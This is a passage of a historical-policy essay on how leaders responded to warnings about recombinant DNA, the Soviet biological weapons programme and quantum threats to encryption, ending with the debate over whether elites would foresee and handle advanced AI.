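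The pause held, unlike the physicists' attempt in 1939 to withhold papers on fission. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that a few experiments should wait, but that most could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Precautions included secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines, which ended the voluntary pause.

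Official rules came three years after the first letter, and the most worrying experiments had stopped after one. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the American ones depended on NIH grants, so the agency could enforce its rules without a law by withholding money. The people who understood the danger were doing the experiments themselves, so the warning did not have to pass through analysts and advisers to reach someone who could act. Scientists also gave up little by stopping. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the technique would revolutionise molecular biology but conceded that it had no practical application yet, so a pause delayed research by some months and threatened no company's sales.

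### What Asilomar left out

Critics complained that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had decided how much risk everyone else should bear. The conference included some lawyers and physicians, but the public had no real part in it. The experts' quick agreement only postponed the political argument. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed its own temporary halt on some of the research while residents looked into it.

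The feared hazards did not appear. No laboratory organism made this way caused an epidemic, and the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. Far more laboratories then did the same kinds of experiment with lighter precautions, and still no such epidemic followed. This suggests that the danger was smaller than the scientists had feared, and that the strict rules were not the only reason for the early absence of accidents. The pause was still a reasonable response to what people knew in 1974, because it did little harm and Berg's committee, which had not predicted a disaster, needed time to find out whether one was likely.

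The omission of weapons was more serious. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe the conference's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with biohazards, which in practice meant accidents. The organisers had some reason to leave weapons to diplomats, since a treaty banning biological weapons was about to come into force. Discussing weapons would hardly have exposed a secret programme. But the scientists best able to judge how an army might use the technique spent the four days discussing how to prevent accidental releases.

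### The treaty and Biopreparat

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them worldwide. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), which summarises the standard history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

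At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. In 1973, the year of Singer and Söll's letter, it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines that hid much of the new work. In 1975, the year of Asilomar, a secret council approved a plan to use genetic engineering to make disease organisms more useful as weapons.

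Much of the pressure for the programme came from scientists. Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, notes that some enterprising biologists saw military money as a way to revive the field. Leitenberg agrees in slides on the book for the University of Maryland (2019), calling the scientists' motive parochial and adding that the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the decision. A Western analyst looking for a military need would therefore have missed part of the reason for the programme.

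American deception might also have contributed to the Soviet decision. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, and after 1969 they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. Other American officials found out in 1971 and stopped the operation. Leitenberg calls it incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not influence the Soviet decision. He bases this on interviews and on Soviet documents that never mention the operation. He is probably right, although the documents date only from 1986 onwards.

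The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and an island test range in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin mass production if a major war approached. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), estimates that the programme employed about 65,000 people, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. These figures rely heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. American agencies thought he exaggerated how much material the programme made, though visitors to the plants later found a surprisingly large capacity.

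Historians also disagree about what weapons the programme produced. Smithson follows Alibek's account of long-range missiles with biological warheads, while Leitenberg found no evidence that any were ever in service. He also reports that in 1990, after nearly two decades of the programme, the Soviet stockpile still contained no genetically modified weapons, although newer types had been tested. Carus points out that no one knows much about how the Soviet military meant to use these weapons.

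### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, died of anthrax. A military laboratory had released spores into the air after someone failed to replace a filter. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what they were treating. About ten days after the release, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat was to blame. The explanation was plausible because people can catch anthrax from infected meat.

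News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. One was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims and knew their symptoms did not fit poisoning from bad meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were damaging the treaty and détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. Between 1986 and 1988 Soviet officials presented the bad-meat story to treaty members in Geneva and to audiences in the United States.

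*Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet issued by the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1986, identified the right laboratory but wrongly blamed the Sverdlovsk accident on an explosion. By then the American government had damaged its credibility by claiming that Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia were spraying a poison known as "yellow rain". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and other scientists showed that the samples were bee droppings. Meselson was also inclined to believe the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, which was false. Outsiders had to judge both American accusations while the government kept most of its evidence secret.

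The proof came after the Soviet Union had collapsed and researchers could visit the city. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) then mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and those places were unlikely to follow the path of the wind. Establishing this in public took 15 years, although the informants had told American intelligence within a year.

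### Why the programme was hard to see

Biological weapons work looks much like ordinary biology. Smithson explains that the same laboratories and fermenters can also be used for medicine, farming or brewing, and that the buildings have few features a satellite could pick out. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, analysts could recognise storage bunkers but could not tell from the outside that the other buildings contained an enormous weapons factory. The programme also needed no test comparable to an atomic explosion, whose debris an aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. American photographs showed the Aral Sea test island as early as 1957, but a 1965 intelligence report did not classify it as a biological test site because its layout was small and unlike known proving grounds.

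The Soviets also used layers of cover stories. Biopreparat's institutes told outsiders that they did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of it. They told many of their own scientists that the secret part was defensive. According to the University of Maryland slides, Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 staff, of whom only 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Many others guessed, but a spy or visiting scientist who questioned an employee at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of choosing someone who had been officially told.

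By the 1980s Western analysts had identified at least seven military sites and suspected genetic engineering, partly from reading Soviet scientific papers. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence too often. British and American officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. A 1969 CIA assessment had concluded that the Soviet military was sceptical of them. Smithson considers that assessment badly wrong, yet she also writes that Soviet commanders had lost interest in biological weapons by the late 1960s. The assessment may therefore have been roughly right in 1969 and wrong two years later, after the Soviet leadership changed its mind.

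Scientific contacts did not reveal the programme either. On 6 and 7 October 1989 a delegation from the National Academy of Sciences met Soviet scientists in Moscow to discuss biological weapons control, and visited a military medical institute in Leningrad. Later that month the director of another Leningrad institute defected and described the programme from the inside.

Inspectors can find a secret biological weapons programme if they have enough access. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors in Iraq kept questioning officials and checking records until Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. This took four years, even though Iraq's programme employed only about 500 people. Iraq had to let the inspectors in because it had lost the war, but nobody could impose similar inspections on the Soviet Union.

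### Pasechnik and the private protests

In late October 1989 the defector Vladimir Pasechnik told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a cover for a network of weapons laboratories that were engineering new disease organisms. The British shared this with Washington. The West's ignorance had until then been mainly an intelligence failure, but British and American leaders now had a detailed warning from a senior insider.

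They moved slowly at first. When President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta on 2–3 December, he did not mention it. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) uses Kremlin documents to reconstruct what followed. The Soviet leaders knew that Pasechnik could expose them and were already arguing about how much to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

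On 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. On 17 May the US secretary of state, James Baker, handed a paper on it to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, during a car journey with only interpreters present. Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, from prepared notes, "We have no biological weapons." But when Alibek brought the official Soviet reply to the protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him privately, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

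Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior British and American officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze, without success. He thinks the documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while denying it. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter, but that letter came before Camp David. Gorbachev may still have known less than he needed to, because the military routinely lied to him as well.

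The first British and American visits to Soviet sites took place in January 1991. Staff had removed what evidence they could and memorised cover stories. The visitors still saw test chambers and safety equipment that the stated research did not require, and they left more suspicious. According to Smithson, Gorbachev had approved an instruction to resume weapons work after the visits.

### Why leaders kept quiet

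Britain and the United States told Moscow that they preferred to settle the matter without public discussion. In the spring of 1990 they were asking Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO and negotiating large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. He was also losing control at home, and in May the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, described him as "less a man in control than an embattled leader" (National Security Archive, 2020). A public accusation might have helped the hardliners who had built the programme and wanted to remove him.

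The British papers show how attention to other subjects could keep biological weapons out of the public record. Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in Moscow on 8 June 1990 and promised him her full support. *Letter from Mr Powell (No 10) to Mr Wall* (Powell, 1990) describes a long conversation about Germany and NATO, but the official volume that reproduces the letter omits its closing paragraphs. The government declassified the full record only in 2016, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* entry for it lists biological weapons among the subjects they discussed. Pasechnik's name stayed out of the British press until January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) printed it.

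Keeping quiet about the Soviet programme was defensible in 1990. Germany united peacefully that October, and in July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Few leaders would have risked either for a public quarrel that might not have closed any laboratories. The case for secrecy weakened once those agreements were secure. Secrecy also prevented legislators and other members of the Biological Weapons Convention from pressing for a remedy, because they did not know about the violation.

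Smithson faults both governments for never applying enough political or economic pressure to close the programme. The events of 1992 only partly support her. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the violation that January at American insistence, and on 11 April he ordered the programme to end. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but never did. After another defector reported that the work was continuing, Britain and the United States obtained a joint statement in Moscow in September. In it, Russia acknowledged that the offensive programme had run until that March and agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories. Alibek defected that autumn, and one American scientist who questioned him still dismissed his account of engineered organisms as "sheer fantasy".

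The agreement failed because it gave each side a right to visit the other's sites. Russian negotiators demanded access to American military laboratories overseas, and insisted on settling definitions and procedures before allowing visits to Russian military sites. Talks stopped in 1996 without any visits to those Russian sites, even though the violation was public by then and the Russian president had formally renounced it. Publicity alone would therefore probably not have ended the programme in 1990.

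Two other forms of pressure achieved more. In 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo had begun planning to destroy its stockpile because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors to its sites. In the 1990s the United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work, which gave Western experts regular access to them. The defence ministry did not depend on that money, and its three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. In 2025 the US government reported that Russia was extensively modernising sites from the old programme.

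## Quantum computers and the replacement of encryption, 1970–2026

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one. The US government has nevertheless accepted the warning, chosen replacement methods and set dates for adopting them. British government mathematicians secretly invented the encryption at risk several years before anyone published it.

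### A secret invention

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. Public-key encryption removes this step. Each person publishes one key and keeps a second one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

James Ellis of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea of public-key encryption in an internal report in 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces it to a wartime telephone researcher who suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line, which the receiver could subtract but an eavesdropper could not. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical mathematical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another.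 In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea without knowing of the British work. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records GCHQ's claim to have found the two best-known methods first: Diffie and Hellman's way of agreeing on a key, and RSA, which three other academics devised soon afterwards.

GCHQ revealed this only in December 1997, when it posted the first of six old papers online, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* attributes the secrecy to a wish to hide how closely GCHQ worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The news surprised specialists such as Blaze (1997), who told a mailing list of cryptographers in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* that he had heard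 intelligence people use the term "non-secret encryption", but that the paper was new to him.

GCHQ therefore hid its work for 27 years, but other mathematicians had the same idea only about six years after Ellis's proposal and three years after Cocks's method. GCHQ also gained little from its lead. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that people were only then considering applications.

One case can't establish how long states usually keep such secrets, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out. A mathematical idea is also unusually easy to hide, because a few people can work it out on paper. A large quantum computer would be harder to hide because it would need specialised equipment and many engineers. But a government that had one would have a strong reason to keep it secret, since its rivals would change their encryption as soon as they found out.

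### What Shor showed

RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. The published key contains the product, and anyone who can factor it can work out the private key. In the common version, RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal ones. No ordinary computer can factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time.

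Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one divides successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The method fails for a few starting numbers, in which case one has to try another. With a 617-digit number, the period is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find.

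A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can therefore calculate the remainders for a vast number of powers in one operation, but measuring the result directly would give only one of them, at random. Shor's method makes the possibilities interfere, as waves do, so that the answers that don't fit the period mostly cancel out. A measurement then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the period.

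A similar calculation breaks Diffie and Hellman's method and its more modern version, which uses elliptic curves. Together, these methods establish the secret keys for web browsing and messaging, and produce the digital signatures that show who issued a software update and that nobody has altered it. A large quantum computer could therefore read private messages and make malicious software look genuine. However, once two computers share a key, they encrypt most of their data with other methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, considers the ones it has approved strong enough to resist a quantum computer, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

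### From the warning to the deadlines

Shor's result was a public strategic warning that identified exactly which codes would fail. But it gave no date, and 21 years passed before the NSA announced a change of policy. On 11 August 2015 the agency told its suppliers and clients that it intended to move to quantum-resistant methods, according to Tokolosh's *Cryptographers Brace For Quantum Revolution*, which quotes *Scientific American*.

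Outsiders had to guess what the NSA knew. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) dropped his earlier estimate that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, because the agency was acting as if they would come much sooner. He may have inferred too much, since, as he also pointed out, the NSA handles information that must stay secret for decades. That was reason enough to start early even if practical quantum computers were still far off.

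In 2016 NIST opened a public competition for replacements. Researchers submitted methods and tried to break one another's over several rounds. NIST issued the first three standards in August 2024, one for establishing keys and two for signatures. The key standard relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently on any kind of computer. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists a further May 2026 report on signature methods, so the search for alternatives has continued.

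In May 2022, before the standards were ready, a White House national security memorandum called for federal agencies to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) set out a draft timetable for retiring the old methods. In June 2026 President Trump brought the 2035 target forward for the most important systems with Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). NIST made the timetable final on 27 October 2026.

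| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant methods |
| End of 2030 | Agencies' most important systems use the new methods to establish keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old public-key methods, so anyone still using them must accept the risk |
| End of 2031 | The same important systems use the new methods for signatures |
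| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old methods, and the whole federal transition should be complete |

NIST found that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. At that pace, a transition starting in August 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044, so the government has to match the fastest of the earlier transitions to meet its 2035 target. Holding the competition earlier would have been the cheapest way to gain time, since choosing methods costs far less than installing them, but researchers would have had fewer well-studied candidates to choose from.

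### When a response is already late

Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the Institute for Quantum Computing at the University of Waterloo in Canada, popularised a simple test of whether an organisation has started early enough. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, is the usual reference, and his slides, *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* (Mosca, 2017), define the terms. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that migration takes, and *z* the number of years until someone has a machine that can break the old encryption. The response is already late if

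*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a ministry's data must stay secret for 10 years, moving to new encryption takes 8, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. A message sent at the end of year 8, just before the ministry retires the old encryption, must stay secret until year 18, but the computer can decrypt it in year 15. Only messages sent in the last three years of the move are exposed this way. To avoid this, the ministry would have had to start three years ago or would have to finish in five years.

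An adversary can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available. The adversary stores both the traffic and the public exchange that established its key, then later uses Shor's algorithm to recover the key from that exchange. Replacing the encryption in the meantime protects only new messages, not those already recorded. For long-lived secrets, the useful lead time therefore ends years before the machine exists. If data must stay secret for 25 years and the machine is 15 years away, messages that a ministry has already sent are at risk even if it replaces all its encryption tomorrow.

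There is little public evidence that anyone is collecting encrypted data on a large scale to decrypt later. The executive order describes it as a risk, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* mentions only rumours about some governments. But the NSA said in October 2026 that adversaries already do it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*. The claim is plausible, because intelligence services have long stored messages they could not yet read. Europol, the European Union's police agency, advises organisations to delete sensitive data they do not need, which leaves less to steal.

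Replacing signatures is less urgent because a forger cannot fake a signature until he has a working quantum computer. For most signatures, *x* is therefore close to zero, and only *y* and *z* need to be compared. This may be why the executive order allows an extra year for signatures. Replacement is more urgent for devices that cannot change the signature method they trust after they leave the factory.

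The inequality also shows when waiting is safe. If data must stay secret for only 3 years, the sum in the example is 11, and the organisation has 4 years to spare. The inequality's weakness is that it treats *z* as known, but *z*, unlike the other two quantities, cannot be looked up.

### How large a machine

Researchers cannot predict when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA encryption, but they can estimate how large it must be. Physical qubits make errors so often that a computer has to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under one million, with a running time of less than a week.

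Gidney, who works at Google, kept the 2019 assumptions about hardware, including one error per thousand operations, so the whole reduction came from better methods. He used approximate arithmetic, which needs fewer logical qubits, and stored idle qubits more densely. In his design, 1,280 idle logical qubits take up 430 physical qubits each, while 131 active ones take up 1,352 each. A region for computing brings the total to 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounded up to a million for safety. He saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

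In 2026 other researchers did assume better hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that distant qubits can interact. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gave the lowest of these estimates for RSA-2048, 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit in which one of the two main kinds of error, the bit flip, is very rare. But the calculation requires each qubit to last about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If that time is about an hour, the number of qubits doubles to about 45,000. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company developing cat qubits, so they have an interest in the result.

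Elliptic curves are an easier target because they use much shorter keys. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common 256-bit curve in about 20 minutes. If the machine did half the work in advance, it would need only about 9 minutes once it had the public key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it is recorded.

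| Estimate | Encryption | Hardware | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 67,000–102,000 |
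| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 19,000–26,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 |

The twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 is the most informative comparison, because the hardware assumptions are the same. That fall came entirely from mathematics and design, so an analyst who watched only the hardware would have missed it. The lower figures of 2026 depend on machines that may prove harder to build than larger, simpler ones.

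That kind of progress may become harder to follow. The Google-led team behind the elliptic-curve estimate withheld its circuits because criminals or hostile states might use them. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the key circuit exists and works without seeing it. Szilard's group had tried to keep dangerous results out of print in 1939, and Flerov noticed when American papers on fission disappeared. The Google team kept its method secret but publicised the danger so that users would not overestimate how much time they had. Researchers disagree about this policy. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, has argued both for keeping such results secret and for publishing them in full.

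### How far migration has got

In November 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to prepare for quantum computers and to list their vulnerable systems by 4 May 2023. A month after the deadline, a reporter asked more than 20 agencies whether they had complied, and several could not or would not say, according to FedScoop's *Are federal agencies’ post-quantum cryptography preparations on track?*.

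The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, then examined 24 of them between February 2024 and September 2025. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* reports that one agency had a complete inventory of vulnerable systems. None had a complete estimate of the money it needed or had tested the new methods on its own systems, and eighteen said they lacked the expertise to make an inventory. GAO gave the agencies its full report in September 2025 but did not publish a version until 6 October 2026, so the public findings were a year old and did not reflect the June order.

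Making an inventory of encryption is hard because it is buried in software libraries, security hardware and products from outside suppliers. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that one department told GAO it had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified networks. Bill Newhouse, a NIST engineer quoted in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), said that the order to make inventories came with no new money. American leaders have believed the warning and made a decision, so this case differs from the policy inaction in Moscow before 1945. The delay is in implementation, because agencies have to carry out the order without enough staff or funds.

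Companies can move faster. Babbush and colleagues note that the new methods already protect some internet traffic, and Google plans to finish its migration by 2029. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google had predicted a code-breaking machine could exist as soon as that year, but in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, a Google policy analyst gives 2029 only as the company's migration target.

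### The case for waiting

Sceptics can point out that many people who support the migration don't expect a quantum computer that can break the old encryption soon. GAO reported that experts think one is unlikely within 10 years, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). Gidney supports retiring the old encryption after 2030 but does not expect a large enough machine by then. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of error-free operations, and Pappalardo and colleagues put the limit for a machine without error correction in the thousands.

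There have also been false alarms. Around the start of 2023, Chinese researchers claimed that a computer with 372 qubits could break RSA-2048 by a different method from Shor's. They had used 10 qubits to factor a 48-bit number, a task that is easy for an ordinary computer. A specialist quoted in Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?* objected that the researchers had counted the qubits but ignored the running time. The researchers conceded that it was unclear whether their quantum step was any faster.

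Migration is also expensive. The government estimates that it will cost about $7.1 billion for its priority systems, although MeriTalk's *GAO* notes that much of this would pay for replacing old equipment. The new keys and signatures also take up more space. In slides by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, one new signature method has a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420, compared with 384 bytes for each in RSA-3072, a slightly stronger version of RSA. The larger sizes could cause trouble for satellite navigation and for radio links between cars. Mosca himself warned that a rushed migration would be disruptive and leave security holes.

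These are good arguments against replacing everything at once, but a low probability over 10 years isn't enough to decide whether to begin. If an agency finishes in 2035 and its data must stay secret for another 10 years, the data is safe only if no such machine exists before 2045. For a priority system that meets the 2030 deadline, that date is 2040. Some of the experts GAO cites expect the machine in 10 to 20 years, roughly between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s, so much of this data may already be exposed. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called even the 2031 deadline "too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

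The rule for acting weighs probable losses against costs, and applying it separately to each kind of data answers much of the sceptics' complaint. Early replacement is worth paying for when a diplomatic cable must stay secret for 25 years, even if the quantum computer will probably come late. For data that loses its value in a year or two, the agency can wait until it replaces the equipment anyway, when the new encryption adds much less to the bill.

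## The debate over whether leaders would foresee advanced AI and act

Officials preparing for quantum computers know which codes those machines would break, but nobody has a comparable list of threats from advanced AI, and specialists disagree about whether it will be dangerous at all. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and the more capable systems that might follow it.

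In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser set out a case for trusting political and business leaders to handle advanced AI, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had long warned about such systems. He credited the argument's basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman and presented it for discussion without endorsing it. The argument has four claims: visible signs will precede AGI, leaders will notice them, leaders will have strong personal reasons to act, and they will act well.

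The optimist's case depends on all four claims. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### The four claims and the objections

Muehlhauser gave several reasons to expect visible signs. New ideas in AI often need years of adjustment before they work well, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. He expected announcements that a machine had matched people at some task to come more often as AGI approached. Researchers could also chart how well AI systems improved themselves. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that Muehlhauser published later the same year, the AI researcher Paul Christiano likewise expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete broadly with people was coming.

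Muehlhauser saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive without visible signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued that this could happen because the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, and everyone else judges how far away it is by how hard the problem looks to them. Even the best-informed can be wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also saw a substantial chance that AGI would be like the atomic bomb, with few signs outside the project that built it.

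So far the optimists have been closer to the truth on this point. AI companies publish test results and sell access to their models, so anyone can watch the technology improve. It has been harder to agree on what the improvement means.

Muehlhauser pointed out that information was becoming easier to obtain, which could help leaders notice advanced AI coming. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, added that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, so they should be among the first to understand the danger. Yudkowsky thinks powerful organisations often miss or ignore important facts. He argues that an institution incompetent enough to make a large and obvious mistake usually won't correct itself after the next warning, because the cause of the mistake is still there.

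One participant in the online debate said that in 2001 the businessmen Warren Buffett and Ted Turner noticed that hundreds of Russian nuclear weapons were poorly guarded, and had to start their own organisation because nobody else was dealing with the problem. This overstates the neglect, since the American government had been paying to secure Soviet weapons for about a decade. Another participant replied that he could easily name a dozen cases in which powerful organisations did realise something important. Such examples don't show how often leaders notice, because people remember striking cases and nobody has counted the ordinary ones.

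The most distinctive part of the optimistic case is the claim that leaders would have personal reasons to act. A minister in a rich country may expect to escape the worst of climate change, but could not escape an AI that killed everyone. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, argued that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built an atomic bomb and conquered the world, but nobody would benefit from an AI that ran out of control.

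The economist James Miller objects that a shared interest in survival does not stop a race. In his example, the American and Chinese militaries can each develop superhuman AI quickly or slowly, and going slowly is safer. The United States may hurry in either case, to win if China goes slowly or to avoid losing if China hurries. Each side therefore has a reason to go fast, even though both would prefer that neither did.

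Miller thinks companies face a similar temptation, which he explains with a bet on a horse. The bet pays well if the horse wins, but the world ends if it loses. A gambler might as well bet everything, because any money he kept would be worthless after a loss. This reasoning works only if the race will happen whatever the gambler does. An investor who could prevent a dangerous project by withholding money would have good reason to do so, but one who expects others to pay for it anyway may invest too. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but did not say why.

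The claim that leaders would act well rests partly on precedents. Muehlhauser mentioned that governments had acted effectively against asteroids and were spending large sums on climate change. But asteroids are an unusually easy case, because looking for them is cheap and nobody makes money from them. As counterexamples, he listed the Iraq War, the 2008 financial crisis and the handling of climate change itself. He also suggested, as reasons for optimism, that early AI systems could help make later ones safe and that arms races were not insurmountable.

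Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took hope from another precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally, which he called a "shining example" of relinquishment. But the Soviet Union did not follow, so the example shows only that one government can restrain itself.

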